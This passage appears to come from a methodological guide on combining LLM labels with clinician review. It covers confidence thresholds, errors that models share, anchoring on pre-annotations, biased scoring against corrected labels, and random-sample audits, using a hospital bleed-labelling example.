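These values vary between kinds of record. Models tend to disagree about texts that also divide people, so a reviewer may well fix fewer errors in the records the models disagree about than in ordinary ones. A high chance of error is therefore not enough to justify a review. If two clinicians would label the same summary differently, sending it to one of them mostly replaces the model's guess with a more expensive guess.

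### Confidence thresholds for radiology reports

Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) built *RadAnnotate*, a system that labels chest X-ray reports and uses confidence to decide which labels need an expert. They trained four small language models on 425 reports. Each model marked one kind of phrase: a body part, a finding that was present, a finding that was absent, or an uncertain finding such as "possible edema".

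The researchers then chose a confidence threshold for each kind of phrase, using 256 sentences with reference labels. They scored the labels by dividing the number correct by the total number of correct, extra and missed labels, and looked for the lowest threshold that reached a target score.

| Kind of phrase | Threshold for a score of 0.80 | For 0.85 | For 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
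| Finding absent | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Finding present | 0.36 | 0.91 | never reached |
| Finding uncertain | never reached | never reached | never reached |

A single threshold would have worked poorly for these labels. With a threshold of 0.74, the team would have discarded many good labels for absent findings when aiming for a score of 0.80, and accepted too many poor labels for present findings when aiming for 0.85.

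In a test on 255 other items, the system accepted an item if at least 95 per cent of its labels passed their confidence thresholds. With the loosest thresholds, it accepted 89 per cent of the items. These scored 0.87, and the items left for review scored 0.71. With stricter thresholds, it accepted 55 per cent, which scored 0.92, and the rest scored 0.77. Confidence therefore separated easier items from harder ones, but most labels in the items left for review were still correct, and the accepted items still contained errors.

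The stricter setting would probably save less than the 55 per cent of an expert's time that Shetty and colleagues estimate, at two minutes a report. The 255 items seem to be single sentences rather than whole reports, since they are half of a test set of 511 sentences from 100 reports. A typical report has four or five sentences, and an expert might have to read the whole report because of one doubtful label.

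It is also unclear how Shetty and colleagues treated uncertain findings. They say they sent every report with a predicted uncertain finding to review because no threshold was good enough, but their results list a threshold of zero for these findings, which would accept them all automatically. Sending them to review is the sensible policy, especially because their confidence scores were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.35 before correction and 0.20 after. Correcting the scores for all four kinds of phrase reduced automatic acceptance by 20 per cent at the loosest setting and raised the score of the accepted items from 0.865 to 0.890.

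Thresholds like these also cannot flag a finding the model overlooks, because the model gives confidence scores only to the labels it proposes. For present findings, raising the threshold from 0.36 to 0.91 increased precision from 0.93 to 0.98, but recall at the higher threshold was only 0.76.

### Reviewing only the positive answers

When few records are relevant, a team can send all the model's positive answers to a person and accept all the negative ones. This method doesn't require a confidence score. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles on precision oncology*, used it to screen research articles for randomised trials of cancer treatments that involved genetic or molecular markers.

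They first adjusted a prompt for GPT-3.5 until it found every relevant article in a set of 100. It found six of the seven relevant articles in a second set of 100. The model then screened 1,800 articles and marked 274 as relevant, so people had to check only 15 per cent of the collection.

To test the result, the researchers reviewed a random 300 of the 1,800 in full and found 25 relevant articles.

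| | Model alone | After people checked the positives |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles found | 23 | 23 |
| Relevant articles missed | 2 | 2 |
| Irrelevant articles included | 28 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The human check removed every false positive but recovered neither of the two missed articles, because nobody looked at the negatives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the method depends on a model with very high recall. The model missed two articles among the 249 negatives in the test, and at that rate it would miss about 12 among all 1,526. This estimate is very uncertain because the test included only 25 relevant articles, and the true share of relevant articles missed could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 per cent.

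Having an expert review only the records the model flags works well for some purposes. A researcher who wants 200 clear examples of a bleed needs high precision and can tolerate missing a few. It doesn't suit a hospital that wants to know how many patients bled. Before review, the model's false positives partly offset its misses in the total, but the reviewer removes only the false positives, so the final count is too low.

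### Errors that every model shares

Selecting records by low model confidence or by disagreement between models misses errors that a model makes confidently and other models share. The expert never sees these errors, so they stay in the data, and nobody learns that the guidelines need another rule. The errors are also unlikely to be random. If every model misses bleeds that the notes only imply, the hospital's count of bleeds will be too low for the wards that write the briefest notes.

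Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model can't be relied on to catch most of the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. More accurate models, even from different companies, had more similar errors. The models in that study are now old, but the pattern suggests that better models won't solve the problem by themselves.

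This problem is worse with yes-or-no labels. They have only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong about whether a patient bled will always agree.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If the two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the rate at which both are wrong is:

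p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 summaries describe a bleed. One model misses 5 per cent of them, or 100, and a second model misses 10 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 10 bleeds, and the other 90 that the first model missed would show up as disagreements. If the correlation were 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written answers to true-or-false claims, both would miss about 43, and a reviewer who saw only the disagreements would not see those summaries.

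Larger panels don't help as much as one might hope. The errors of Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. If the models had been independent, they would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. In fact, 9 per cent of their unanimous answers were wrong. In a much larger test, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. That was more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. (Some of the 17 may be faults in the answer key or the automatic marking, which Chen had already had to correct once.)

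Choosing models from different companies seems to do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Mixing model families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. On another measure, that share rose slightly. Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as the similarity of the errors, so a more accurate second model may be a better choice than one whose errors differ more from the first model's.

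Models can also agree on wrong labels in clinical projects. Apartsin and Aperstein built a collection of planned actions from clinical text, such as repeating a blood test in two weeks (*Clinical Intent Extraction*, 2026). They accepted labels on which three models largely agreed and sent the rest to people. In a sample of the accepted labels, 88.4 per cent matched human decisions. In Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' kidney biopsy project, two models gave the same wrong answer in 14 per cent of cases.

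Some shared errors come from the pipeline rather than the models. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, examined a system that searched 15,600 company filings for limits that lenders had placed on borrowers' finances. Four models read the same selected passages under the same instructions. Gun then had other models read a sample of the filings in full. The four models were nearly always right when they all found a limit, but about 5 per cent of the filings in which they all found none did contain one.

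Gun traced all 16 sampled misses to something the four models shared, such as the choice of passages, the wording of the prompt or a rule for discarding answers. None was a clause the models simply overlooked. The true figure may be higher, because the models that read the full filings could also have missed some limits.

This result matters for teams that show their models short passages. If the software leaves out the social worker's remark about uncollected tablets, six models will agree that the patient was taking apixaban, so the vote entropy will be zero. Giving one of the models the full note would probably help more than adding a seventh model that reads the same passage.

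Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that needs no reference labels. They give each model two opposite statements in separate prompts, such as "the patient bled" and "the patient did not bleed". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. In tests on written answers, the check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted, after the team adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes. The check misses models that consistently give the wrong answer, and a random sample of the accepted answers is the only dependable way to find out how often that happens.

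Between those samples, other kinds of records can expose some of the shared errors. A "no bleed" label looks doubtful if laboratory data show a sharp fall in haemoglobin and the blood bank issued two units of red cells that day. Pharmacy records might show that the patient with the uncollected tablets had received no apixaban since early March. These records can also mislead, because a patient may have tablets left over or a supply from another pharmacy. But their errors don't come from misreading the note, so a conflict with the model's label is a good reason to send the summary to a clinician, even when every model agrees.

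## Correcting model suggestions or labelling without them

When the clinician reads that summary, the screen can show the model's "no bleed" or leave it out. Showing it may save time, but it may also change the clinician's answer. People who see a suggested answer tend to give one close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, for example by not looking for what it failed to flag.

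A team can arrange the work in four ways:

1. A person labels the note without seeing a suggestion. This is a blind label.
2. A person corrects pre-annotations, which are labels the model has already filled in.
3. A person gives a blind label, then sees the model's answer and can change their own.
4. One person labels blind while the model labels separately, and an expert sees only the cases where the two differ.

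The table gives rough labelling times for 200 notes. They are based on a study, described below, in which cancer research staff took a median of 428 seconds a note from scratch and 242 seconds with a model's help. The table also assumes that the person and the model disagree on 40 of the notes. Someone who has just read a note might need two minutes to reconsider it, while an expert who is new to it would need the full 428 seconds.

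| Arrangement | Wrong labels | Omissions | Time for 200 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | The person's own slips remain | The person's own omissions remain | 23.8 hours |
| Correcting pre-annotations | Catches the model's obvious errors | Catches few of the model's omissions | 13.4 hours |
| Blind, then the model's answer | Catches slips by either | Catches omissions by either | 25.1 hours |
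| Expert sees only differences | Catches slips by either | Catches omissions by either | 23.8 hours for the first reader, 4.8 for the expert |

In the last two arrangements, a mistake by either the person or the model produces a disagreement, but a mistake that both make goes undetected. Gao and colleagues combined the two arrangements by showing annotators the model's output only after their first judgement and having an expert review disagreements. The fourth arrangement saves money only if the first reader costs less than the expert.

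### How much time correction saves

Goel, Gueta and colleagues tested correction on 216 discharge summaries in *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023). PaLM 2, a Google model that is long out of date, marked each medication with its dose, route, frequency and duration, and experts corrected the result. This took a mean of 11.3 minutes per summary, compared with 26.7 minutes without the model.

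That comparison overstates how much the model helped any one person. In the slower method, one person labelled from scratch and an expert corrected the labels, so much of the saving came from using one person instead of two. On 93 of the summaries, an expert had also labelled from scratch. The expert took 16.2 minutes without the model and 12.0 minutes when correcting its suggestions, a saving of 26 per cent, and F1 was 0.90 either way. The reference labels came from a 2009 competition, so the model could not have influenced them.

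A more recent study, *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a larger time saving. These events are side effects of cancer drugs that stimulate the immune system, such as inflammation of the lungs or colon. Sixteen research coordinators and a research nurse each labelled 20 notes, half with a model's help and half without, in random order. For six kinds of event, they recorded the severity, whether the clinician blamed the drug, and how certain the clinician was. With the model's help, median time fell 43.5 per cent, from 428 to 242 seconds.

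Some of this saving may have come from better software. Staff working with the model had a purpose-built screen with keyboard shortcuts and highlighted evidence, while the others used a spreadsheet. A third group with the same screen but no suggestions would have separated the effect of the software from that of the suggestions.

Crowdworkers in the experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* took 54 seconds to label a quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the extra time. The suggestions also gave them more to read. Finding the evidence took little time to begin with because the quotations averaged only about 100 words, whereas it is much of the work in labelling a long clinical note.

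Suggestions also save little time when the reader has already found the phrase to label. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, had 18 clinicians, 14 of them still medical students, link phrases in hospital notes to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 medical concepts. Choosing a concept took a median of seven seconds from scratch and five seconds when the software had suggested the right one. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians took an average of five seconds longer than those working from scratch. With 81 per cent of the suggestions correct, the average saving was about 0.7 seconds per phrase.

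### What reviewers catch and what they miss

The clinicians in that study corrected most of the wrong concepts. The median clinician accepted 17 per cent of them, although one accepted 8 per cent and another 58 per cent. Clinicians' earlier accuracy on the task did not predict how many they would accept. Ten clinicians let the software label a patient's persistent cough as "persistence", a term for mental perseverance. Flagging some suggestions as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

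Clinicians were worse at removing marks from phrases that should have had none, such as "sister", and kept a third of those marks. They were worse still at finding concepts the software had missed. Those who saw suggestions found a median of 58 per cent of these concepts, while those who saw none found 74 per cent.

Only three people worked without suggestions in that part of the study, so the gap could partly reflect who they were. But Levy and colleagues had also tested everyone before the software suggested which phrases to mark. Clinicians who then received suggestions found, on average, 12 percentage points fewer of the harder concepts than before, while those who didn't found 4 points more. Everyone who received suggestions said the suggestions made the remaining concepts easier to mark, so reviewers' own reports are a poor measure of whether a tool helps them.

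Suggestions still raised the total. They covered about 76 per cent of the concepts, mostly simple ones whose wording exactly matched the vocabulary. Applying the study's percentages to 1,000 concepts gives roughly these results:

| | Found among 760 with suggestions | Found among 240 without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 676 | 178 | 854 |
| Correcting pre-annotations | 752 | 139 | 891 |
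| Blind, then suggestions (estimate) | 752 | 178 | 930 |

The last row assumes that people who had finished their own search would accept the correct suggestions they had missed. Nobody in the study worked this way, though Levy and colleagues propose something similar, with a second annotator adding missing items from the suggestions. Pre-annotation gained 76 concepts that software could find unaided and lost 39 that needed a person. This is a bad result for a team that plans to train a model on the labels, because the model would learn to omit the same kinds of concepts.

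The two clinical studies lead to opposite advice about how many labels a model should suggest. Goel and colleagues tuned their model to suggest too many, because they expected experts to delete labels faster than they could add them. In their timings, each missing label added about 17 seconds and each label that needed changing added about 21, while deletions added no measurable time. But the estimate for deletions was so imprecise that they could have taken as long as additions. Levy and colleagues would have the software suggest only labels with fairly high confidence, because reviewers leave so many incorrect suggestions in place.

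The medication results suggest that experts can successfully correct suggestions from a model that marks too much. For every 100 details in the reference labels, PaLM 2 missed 15 and added about 27 wrong ones. After the experts' corrections, 8 were missing and 11 were wrong. The two-person method, which started without the model, ended with about 9 of each. The experts therefore removed most of the wrong details, and a hospital searching for dangerous drug interactions would probably accept the slightly higher number that remained in return for fewer omissions.

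Some wrong labels are also much easier to notice than others. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 crowdworkers checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had planted four kinds of error:

| Planted error | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A mistyped or invented figure | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
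| A figure that broke one of the task's rules | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. Workers spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these errors the same people would have made without them, and the questions about rules may just have been hard. Still, the same difference is likely to arise in clinical work. A reviewer who sees "Hb 17" when the note has 71 will probably correct it, but may approve the label "bleed" for bleeding during surgery because they have forgotten that the guidelines exclude it.

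How a person rejects a suggestion also matters a little. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. Where missed errors are the greater worry, reviewers should be able to reject a label with one click and supply the right answer later. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

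### How far suggestions can move the labels

The strongest evidence of anchoring comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the workers labelled quotations from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five workers labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

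Without suggestions, the crowd's labels included 40 per cent of those GPT-4 had proposed. When workers could see its proposals, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, whether or not they were told the proposals came from AI. The unassisted crowd applied one theme, "basing decisions on data", to 4 of the 200 quotations, while workers who had seen the suggestions applied it to 19. A health department using these labels to find out why people got vaccinated could reach different conclusions depending on which set it used.

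Some of the added labels may have been right, since a suggestion can remind people of a label they would have left out. The unassisted crowd is also a weak standard, because its members agreed only poorly to moderately on most themes. The suggestions changed the labels a great deal, but without separate expert labels, nobody can tell how many of the 15 extra quotations belonged under that theme or how much worse the labels became.

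Model suggestions probably influence clinicians less, because the dose of a drug is usually written in the note, whereas the theme of a conversation is partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians can also use their own knowledge to reject a bad suggestion. In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), trained reviewers used GPT-3.5 to help judge whether the design of a clinical trial could have biased its results, and they replaced 42 per cent of its answers. Without their corrections, the model would have rated 101 of the 276 trials as high risk, but the reviewers rated 47 that way. The researchers did not test whether the model's suggestions had influenced the reviewers when they kept its answers.

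The problem persists even when reviewers are experts or the questions are factual. Beck and colleagues' tables had objectively correct answers, and most workers missed the errors that broke a rule. Levy and colleagues' medical students and graduates knew far more medicine than a crowdworker, but they searched less thoroughly when labels were already on the screen. The work needed to find an error seems to matter at least as much as the reviewer's expertise. An expert can check a suggested dose by reading one line, but has to search the whole note, as if it were unlabelled, to discover that the model omitted a second anticoagulant.

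For the bleeding project, it would therefore be reasonable to let clinicians correct pre-filled drug names, doses and haemoglobin results. When a label depends on a rule, a judgement about cause, or the absence of something from the whole note, they should label first and see the model's answer afterwards. Clinicians can use both methods on the same note if the screen hides the suggestions for the second group of labels until they have answered.

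### Why a model cannot be scored on labels it suggested

Suppose the hospital measures the model's accuracy against labels that a clinician has corrected. Of the 100 summaries from the start, 20 describe a bleed. The model finds 16 of the bleeds, misses 4 and wrongly labels 8 other summaries "bleed", so its true F1 is 0.73.

1. The clinician sees the model's labels and removes 4 of the 8 false alarms. The other 4 look plausible and stay.
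2. The clinician notices 1 of the 4 missed bleeds. The other 3 remain "no bleed".
3. The corrected set now contains 21 bleeds: the 16 that the model found, the 4 false alarms that stayed and the 1 that the clinician added.
4. The hospital compares the model's original 24 "bleed" labels with these 21, and 20 match. Precision is 20 ÷ 24, or 0.83, and recall is 20 ÷ 21, or 0.95.
5. F1 is now 0.89, although the model hasn't changed.

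The 7 errors that the clinician overlooked count as correct answers. A less careful clinician would have given the model an even higher score, and one who approved everything would have given it a perfect 1.00.

This method can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. A second model that labelled all 100 summaries correctly would be scored as finding only 17 of the 21 "bleeds" in the corrected set, because the other 4 were never bleeds. It would also be marked wrong on the 3 real bleeds that the set leaves out.

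| | F1 against the truth | F1 against the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model that made the suggestions | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The clinician's corrections still improved the labels, which have an F1 of 0.83 against the truth, higher than the model's own. The hospital may well want to use the corrected labels to count bleeds, but it can't use them to judge how good the model is.

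GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from crowdworkers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. On one theme, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A majority vote of five people didn't prevent the increase, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

Chintalapati and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping two sets of labels. Their experts assessed 245 trials entirely by hand and 276 with the model's help. The researchers published both sets but scored models only on the one assessed by hand.

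Showing people the model's answer after they label blind avoids biasing the model's score only if the team saves the original label. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who changes their answer after seeing that the model disagrees will then match the model, so these changes can only raise its score. Some of the changes will be corrections. To find out which, the team can send the disagreements to another clinician without revealing which answer came from the model. This review misses errors that the first clinician and the model share, so the resulting score is likely to be slightly too high.

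### What higher agreement means

Teams often check labels by measuring how well reviewers agree, and assistance can greatly increase agreement. Gallifant and colleagues measured agreement separately for two sets of ten notes, using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two reviewers. The accuracy figures compare individual labels with references that people made by hand.

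| Label | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model | Agreement alone | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 80.0% | 84.3% | 0.22 and 0.51 | 0.85 and 0.82 |
| Whether the clinician blamed the drug | 86.4% | 92.8% | 0.22 and 0.42 | 0.86 and 0.75 |
| Clinician's certainty | 79.8% | 85.5% | 0.18 and 0.44 | 0.84 and 0.74 |

The gains on the last two labels are unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence on severity is weaker. Of the 14 participants whose accuracy on severity differed between the two methods, only 8 did better with the model. Under a stricter measure, which counted a note as correct only if all six current severity grades were right, the share of correct notes rose from 19.4 to 25.9 per cent, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

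With the model's help, agreement between reviewers rose far more than their accuracy. About 19 per cent of their grades for current events were still wrong, yet they mostly gave the same grades. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed much more often, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Some of these may have been errors in the reference, since grading severity requires judgement. Gallifant and colleagues think anchoring probably explains the increased agreement, but acknowledge that their study can't distinguish greater consistency from complacency.

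Agreement can rise even while accuracy falls. Suppose two reviewers answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent of the time. Now show both of them suggestions from a model that is also right 80 per cent of the time. If each keeps nine suggestions in ten, whether right or wrong, and independently reverses the tenth, then:

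- accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent;
- agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent.

But higher agreement can also come from better judgement. If two reviewers notice a sentence only because it is highlighted, both may change a wrong answer to the right one. Participants in the adverse event study particularly valued the highlighting, which may account for some of their improvement.

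A team can separate these explanations by planting errors and including a group with no suggestions. Levy and colleagues did both, and two of the five clinicians who saw a badly placed mark kept it, even though it ran from the end of one sentence into the start of the next. Nobody who worked without that suggestion marked the same words, so the suggestion almost certainly caused the error. Gallifant and colleagues randomised assistance but didn't plant errors. Beck and colleagues did plant them, but had no group without suggestions.

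For the bleeding project, the team could take 60 summaries whose labels clinicians have already settled without a model. Three other clinicians would each review all 60, seeing a correct suggestion on 20, a wrong one on 20 and none on 20. The team would rotate the summaries so that each appears once in every condition. That gives 60 answers per condition, enough to detect a large effect.

If suggestions mainly improve judgement, the clinicians should do better with correct suggestions than with none, and no worse with wrong ones. If suggestions mainly anchor the clinicians, they will often repeat the planted errors. Suppose they give the planted answer in 18 of 60 cases when it is suggested and in 6 of 60 when they see no suggestion. The difference of 20 percentage points estimates how often a wrong suggestion causes an error the clinician would otherwise have avoided. This effect may vary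 by label. For example, clinicians may be able to safely correct suggested drug names but need to judge the cause of a bleed before seeing the model's suggestion.

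## Checking the labels no expert reviewed

Clinicians won't review most of the summaries in the bleeding project. Suppose the team sends clinicians 2,000 of the 10,000 summaries and accepts the model's labels for the remaining 8,000. If the model misreads a phrase the same way every time, the mistake can stay in those 8,000 labels no matter how carefully the clinicians review the other 2,000.

A clinician therefore needs to check the accepted labels too, by labelling a random sample of the same texts without seeing the model's answers. Sampling only texts where the models had low confidence or disagreed would miss errors that the models share, and a clinician who could see the model's answers would overlook some of its mistakes. Skimming the accepted labels for anything odd has both problems.

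### No errors in 300

Suppose a clinician labels a random sample of 300 accepted summaries, which takes ten hours at two minutes each, and agrees with the model every time. The model may still have mislabelled other summaries. If 1 per cent of its labels were wrong, the probability of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, which still allows up to about 80 wrong labels among the 8,000.

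For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this rule, from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, to surgeons who report a series of operations without a single death. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives these results:

| Labels checked, all correct | Error rate could be as high as | Wrong labels among 8,000 |
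|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1,770 |
| 24 | 12% | 940 |
| 100 | 3% | 240 |
| 300 | 1% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 |

A perfect score on a dozen items is weak evidence that a model is accurate. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, a study of facts that models extracted from research on cancer immunotherapy, a human expert first checked 13 facts from one model and 12 from another and found no errors. After further checking, the totals were 36 correct out of 37 for the first model and 23 out of 26 for the second, an error rate of about 12 per cent for the second.

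Even a 1 per cent error rate can be high when the label is rare. If the accepted pile contains 400 real bleeds and all 80 errors are missed bleeds, the model has missed a fifth of them.

### Correcting the count

If the hospital mainly wants to know how many patients bled, a blind sample can correct the model's total. Suppose the model flags 900 of the 10,000 summaries, or 9.0 per cent. A clinician labels a random 500 of the 10,000 and finds that the model missed 13 bleeds and raised 3 false alarms. The model's count for the sample is 10 too low, or 2.0 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 11.0 per cent.

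The model labelled 484 of the 500 summaries correctly (96.8 per cent), but its total was nearly a fifth too low. The error in the total depends on how far the individual errors cancel out, and here most of them went in the same direction. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example. In a simulated analysis that treated labels with 90 per cent accuracy as if they were all correct, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true answer only 40 per cent of the time.

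The general formula for the corrected rate is:

(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ)

Here f is the model's label and Y the expert's, each 1 for a bleed and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers all N records and the second covers the n records in the sample. The 95 per cent interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the differences Y − f. In the example:

- σ² is 16/500 − 0.02², or 0.0316;
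- the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0316/500), or 1.6 percentage points;
- the interval runs from about 9.4 to 12.6 per cent.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They note that survey statisticians already knew this version as the difference estimator. Their interval also includes a term for the variance of the model's labels divided by N, needed if the hospital treats its 10,000 summaries as a sample of a larger population, such as future patients. Including this term widens the interval slightly, to between 9.3 and 12.7 per cent.

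Using the model's labels gives a more precise estimate from the same number of clinician-labelled summaries. If the sample contained 55 bleeds, the clinician's labels alone would also give a rate of 11.0 per cent, but with a wider interval, from 8.3 to 13.7. Without the model, the clinician would need to label about 1,550 summaries to get an interval as narrow as the one obtained with it.

A poor model doesn't bias the corrected rate, but it can make its confidence interval wider than the one from the expert's labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less informative.

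Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for questions such as whether bleeds are more common with one anticoagulant than another. It gives every record an adjusted value:

g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the expert's label, R is 1 if the expert labelled the record and 0 if not, and π is the record's chance of selection. Suppose the team uses the model's label as g. The expert labels 500 of the 10,000 records, so π is 0.05. A missed bleed in the sample then gets a value of 0 + 20 × (1 − 0), or 20, and a false alarm gets 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19. All other records keep the model's label. The average of the 10,000 values is 0.11, the same corrected rate as before.

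A value of 20 or −19 can't go in a patient's record. The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels. At the sample's error rates, the 10,000 summaries contain about 260 missed bleeds and 60 false alarms, and the clinician has identified only 16 of these errors. The corrected rate would be good enough for an annual report on bleeding, but a hospital that wanted to contact every patient who had bled would still miss most of the 260.

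The team must also keep the 500 summaries out of the prompt and the guidelines until it has calculated the rate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same labelled cases to build a model and to correct it makes the errors look too small and the interval too narrow. After calculating the rate, the team may well draw a new rule from the 13 missed bleeds, but it would then need a fresh sample to measure the improvement.

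### Rare labels and small groups

If only 20 summaries describe a bleed into a joint, a random 500 will contain about one of them. The team can again divide the records into groups, or strata, but for an audit it must choose at random within each one. This stratified sampling lets it look harder where it expects errors. This invented example uses laboratory and blood bank data to find suspicious "no bleed" labels:

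| Stratum | Summaries | Sampled | Errors found | Change to the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "bleed" | 900 | 100 | 7 false alarms | −63 |
| "No bleed", but a transfusion or sharp fall in haemoglobin | 600 | 200 | 60 missed | +180 |
| All other "no bleed" labels | 8,500 | 200 | 2 missed | +85 |

Each error's weight is the number of summaries in its stratum divided by the number sampled, so a false alarm counts as 9 summaries and a missed bleed in the last row as 42.5. The corrected count is 900 − 63 + 180 + 85, or 1,102. Averaging the 500 results without these weights would raise the rate from 9 to 20 per cent, because the team deliberately oversampled suspicious cases.

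The last stratum needs review even though errors are rare there, because it contains an estimated 85 missed bleeds and accounts for most of the uncertainty in the total. When a chart review selects patients by their characteristics, every pattern of review must have some chance of selection, and the analysis must weight records by the inverse of that chance (*Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, 2026).

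Patient groups need their own samples too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, applies the 3 ÷ n rule separately to groups defined by age or sex. Suppose 5 per cent of the accepted summaries concern patients who needed an interpreter. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. If the clinician found no errors in those 15, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 18 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the clinician would have to label 300 of the group's summaries and find no errors.

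Error rates also differ between labels. *Addressing errors in multiple variables using generalized raking and cumulative probability models* (2026) describes a stratified chart review of 726 records from a study of 10,132 pregnancies. Insurance status was wrong in 25 per cent of the reviewed records, depression in 13 per cent and tobacco use in 11 per cent, while age at delivery had no errors. Researchers could have learned little about any one variable from an average over all of them.

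The doctors who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract* sampled each section of the discharge summary separately. The team wanted a margin of 6 percentage points and cautiously assumed 80 per cent accuracy, which required 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.06², or 171 cases per section. Accuracy ranged from 92.2 per cent for test results to 99.8 per cent for allergies. The team sensibly stopped changing the pipeline before this check, but the doctors saw each extraction beside the source text instead of labelling blind, so they may have missed some errors. They also left out sections extracted entirely by fixed rules, reasoning that such rules are predictable and easy to inspect. But a fixed rule can be consistently wrong, and a few blind labels would help to find such errors.

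### Auditing again after a change

An audit applies only to the records and pipeline that the team sampled. Egami and colleagues say their method doesn't cover documents that were unavailable when the experts did their labelling. If the hospital introduces a note template that prints "bleeding risk discussed" in every summary, the model may begin to flag patients who never bled, and last year's audit can't show those errors.

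The team can check a new model or prompt without more work from the clinician. The clinician labelled the 500 summaries without seeing the old model's answers, so the team can run the new version on the same summaries and recalculate the error rate. This works only if nobody has used those summaries to improve the new version. A new template requires new labels, but only for notes written with it.

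The team could also have a clinician label 25 random summaries every month, which would take about 50 minutes. That adds up to 300 summaries a year, but the team should pool the months only if the model, the prompt and the notes have stayed much the same.

### A model as adjudicator

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, a February 2026 study by the company Banting Health AI, included a random check in a process that relied mostly on models. The company needed reference labels for 23 clinical trial protocols, some more than 100 pages long. It created them in four steps:

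1. A person, GPT-4o and Claude 3 each extracted the same information.
2. GPT-5 read the full protocol and the three versions, in random order and without knowing who or what had produced them. It chose one or wrote its own, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. Two experts divided the 40 answers with the lowest confidence between them and confirmed 35.
4. Both experts reviewed 24 other answers, chosen at random, and confirmed all 24.

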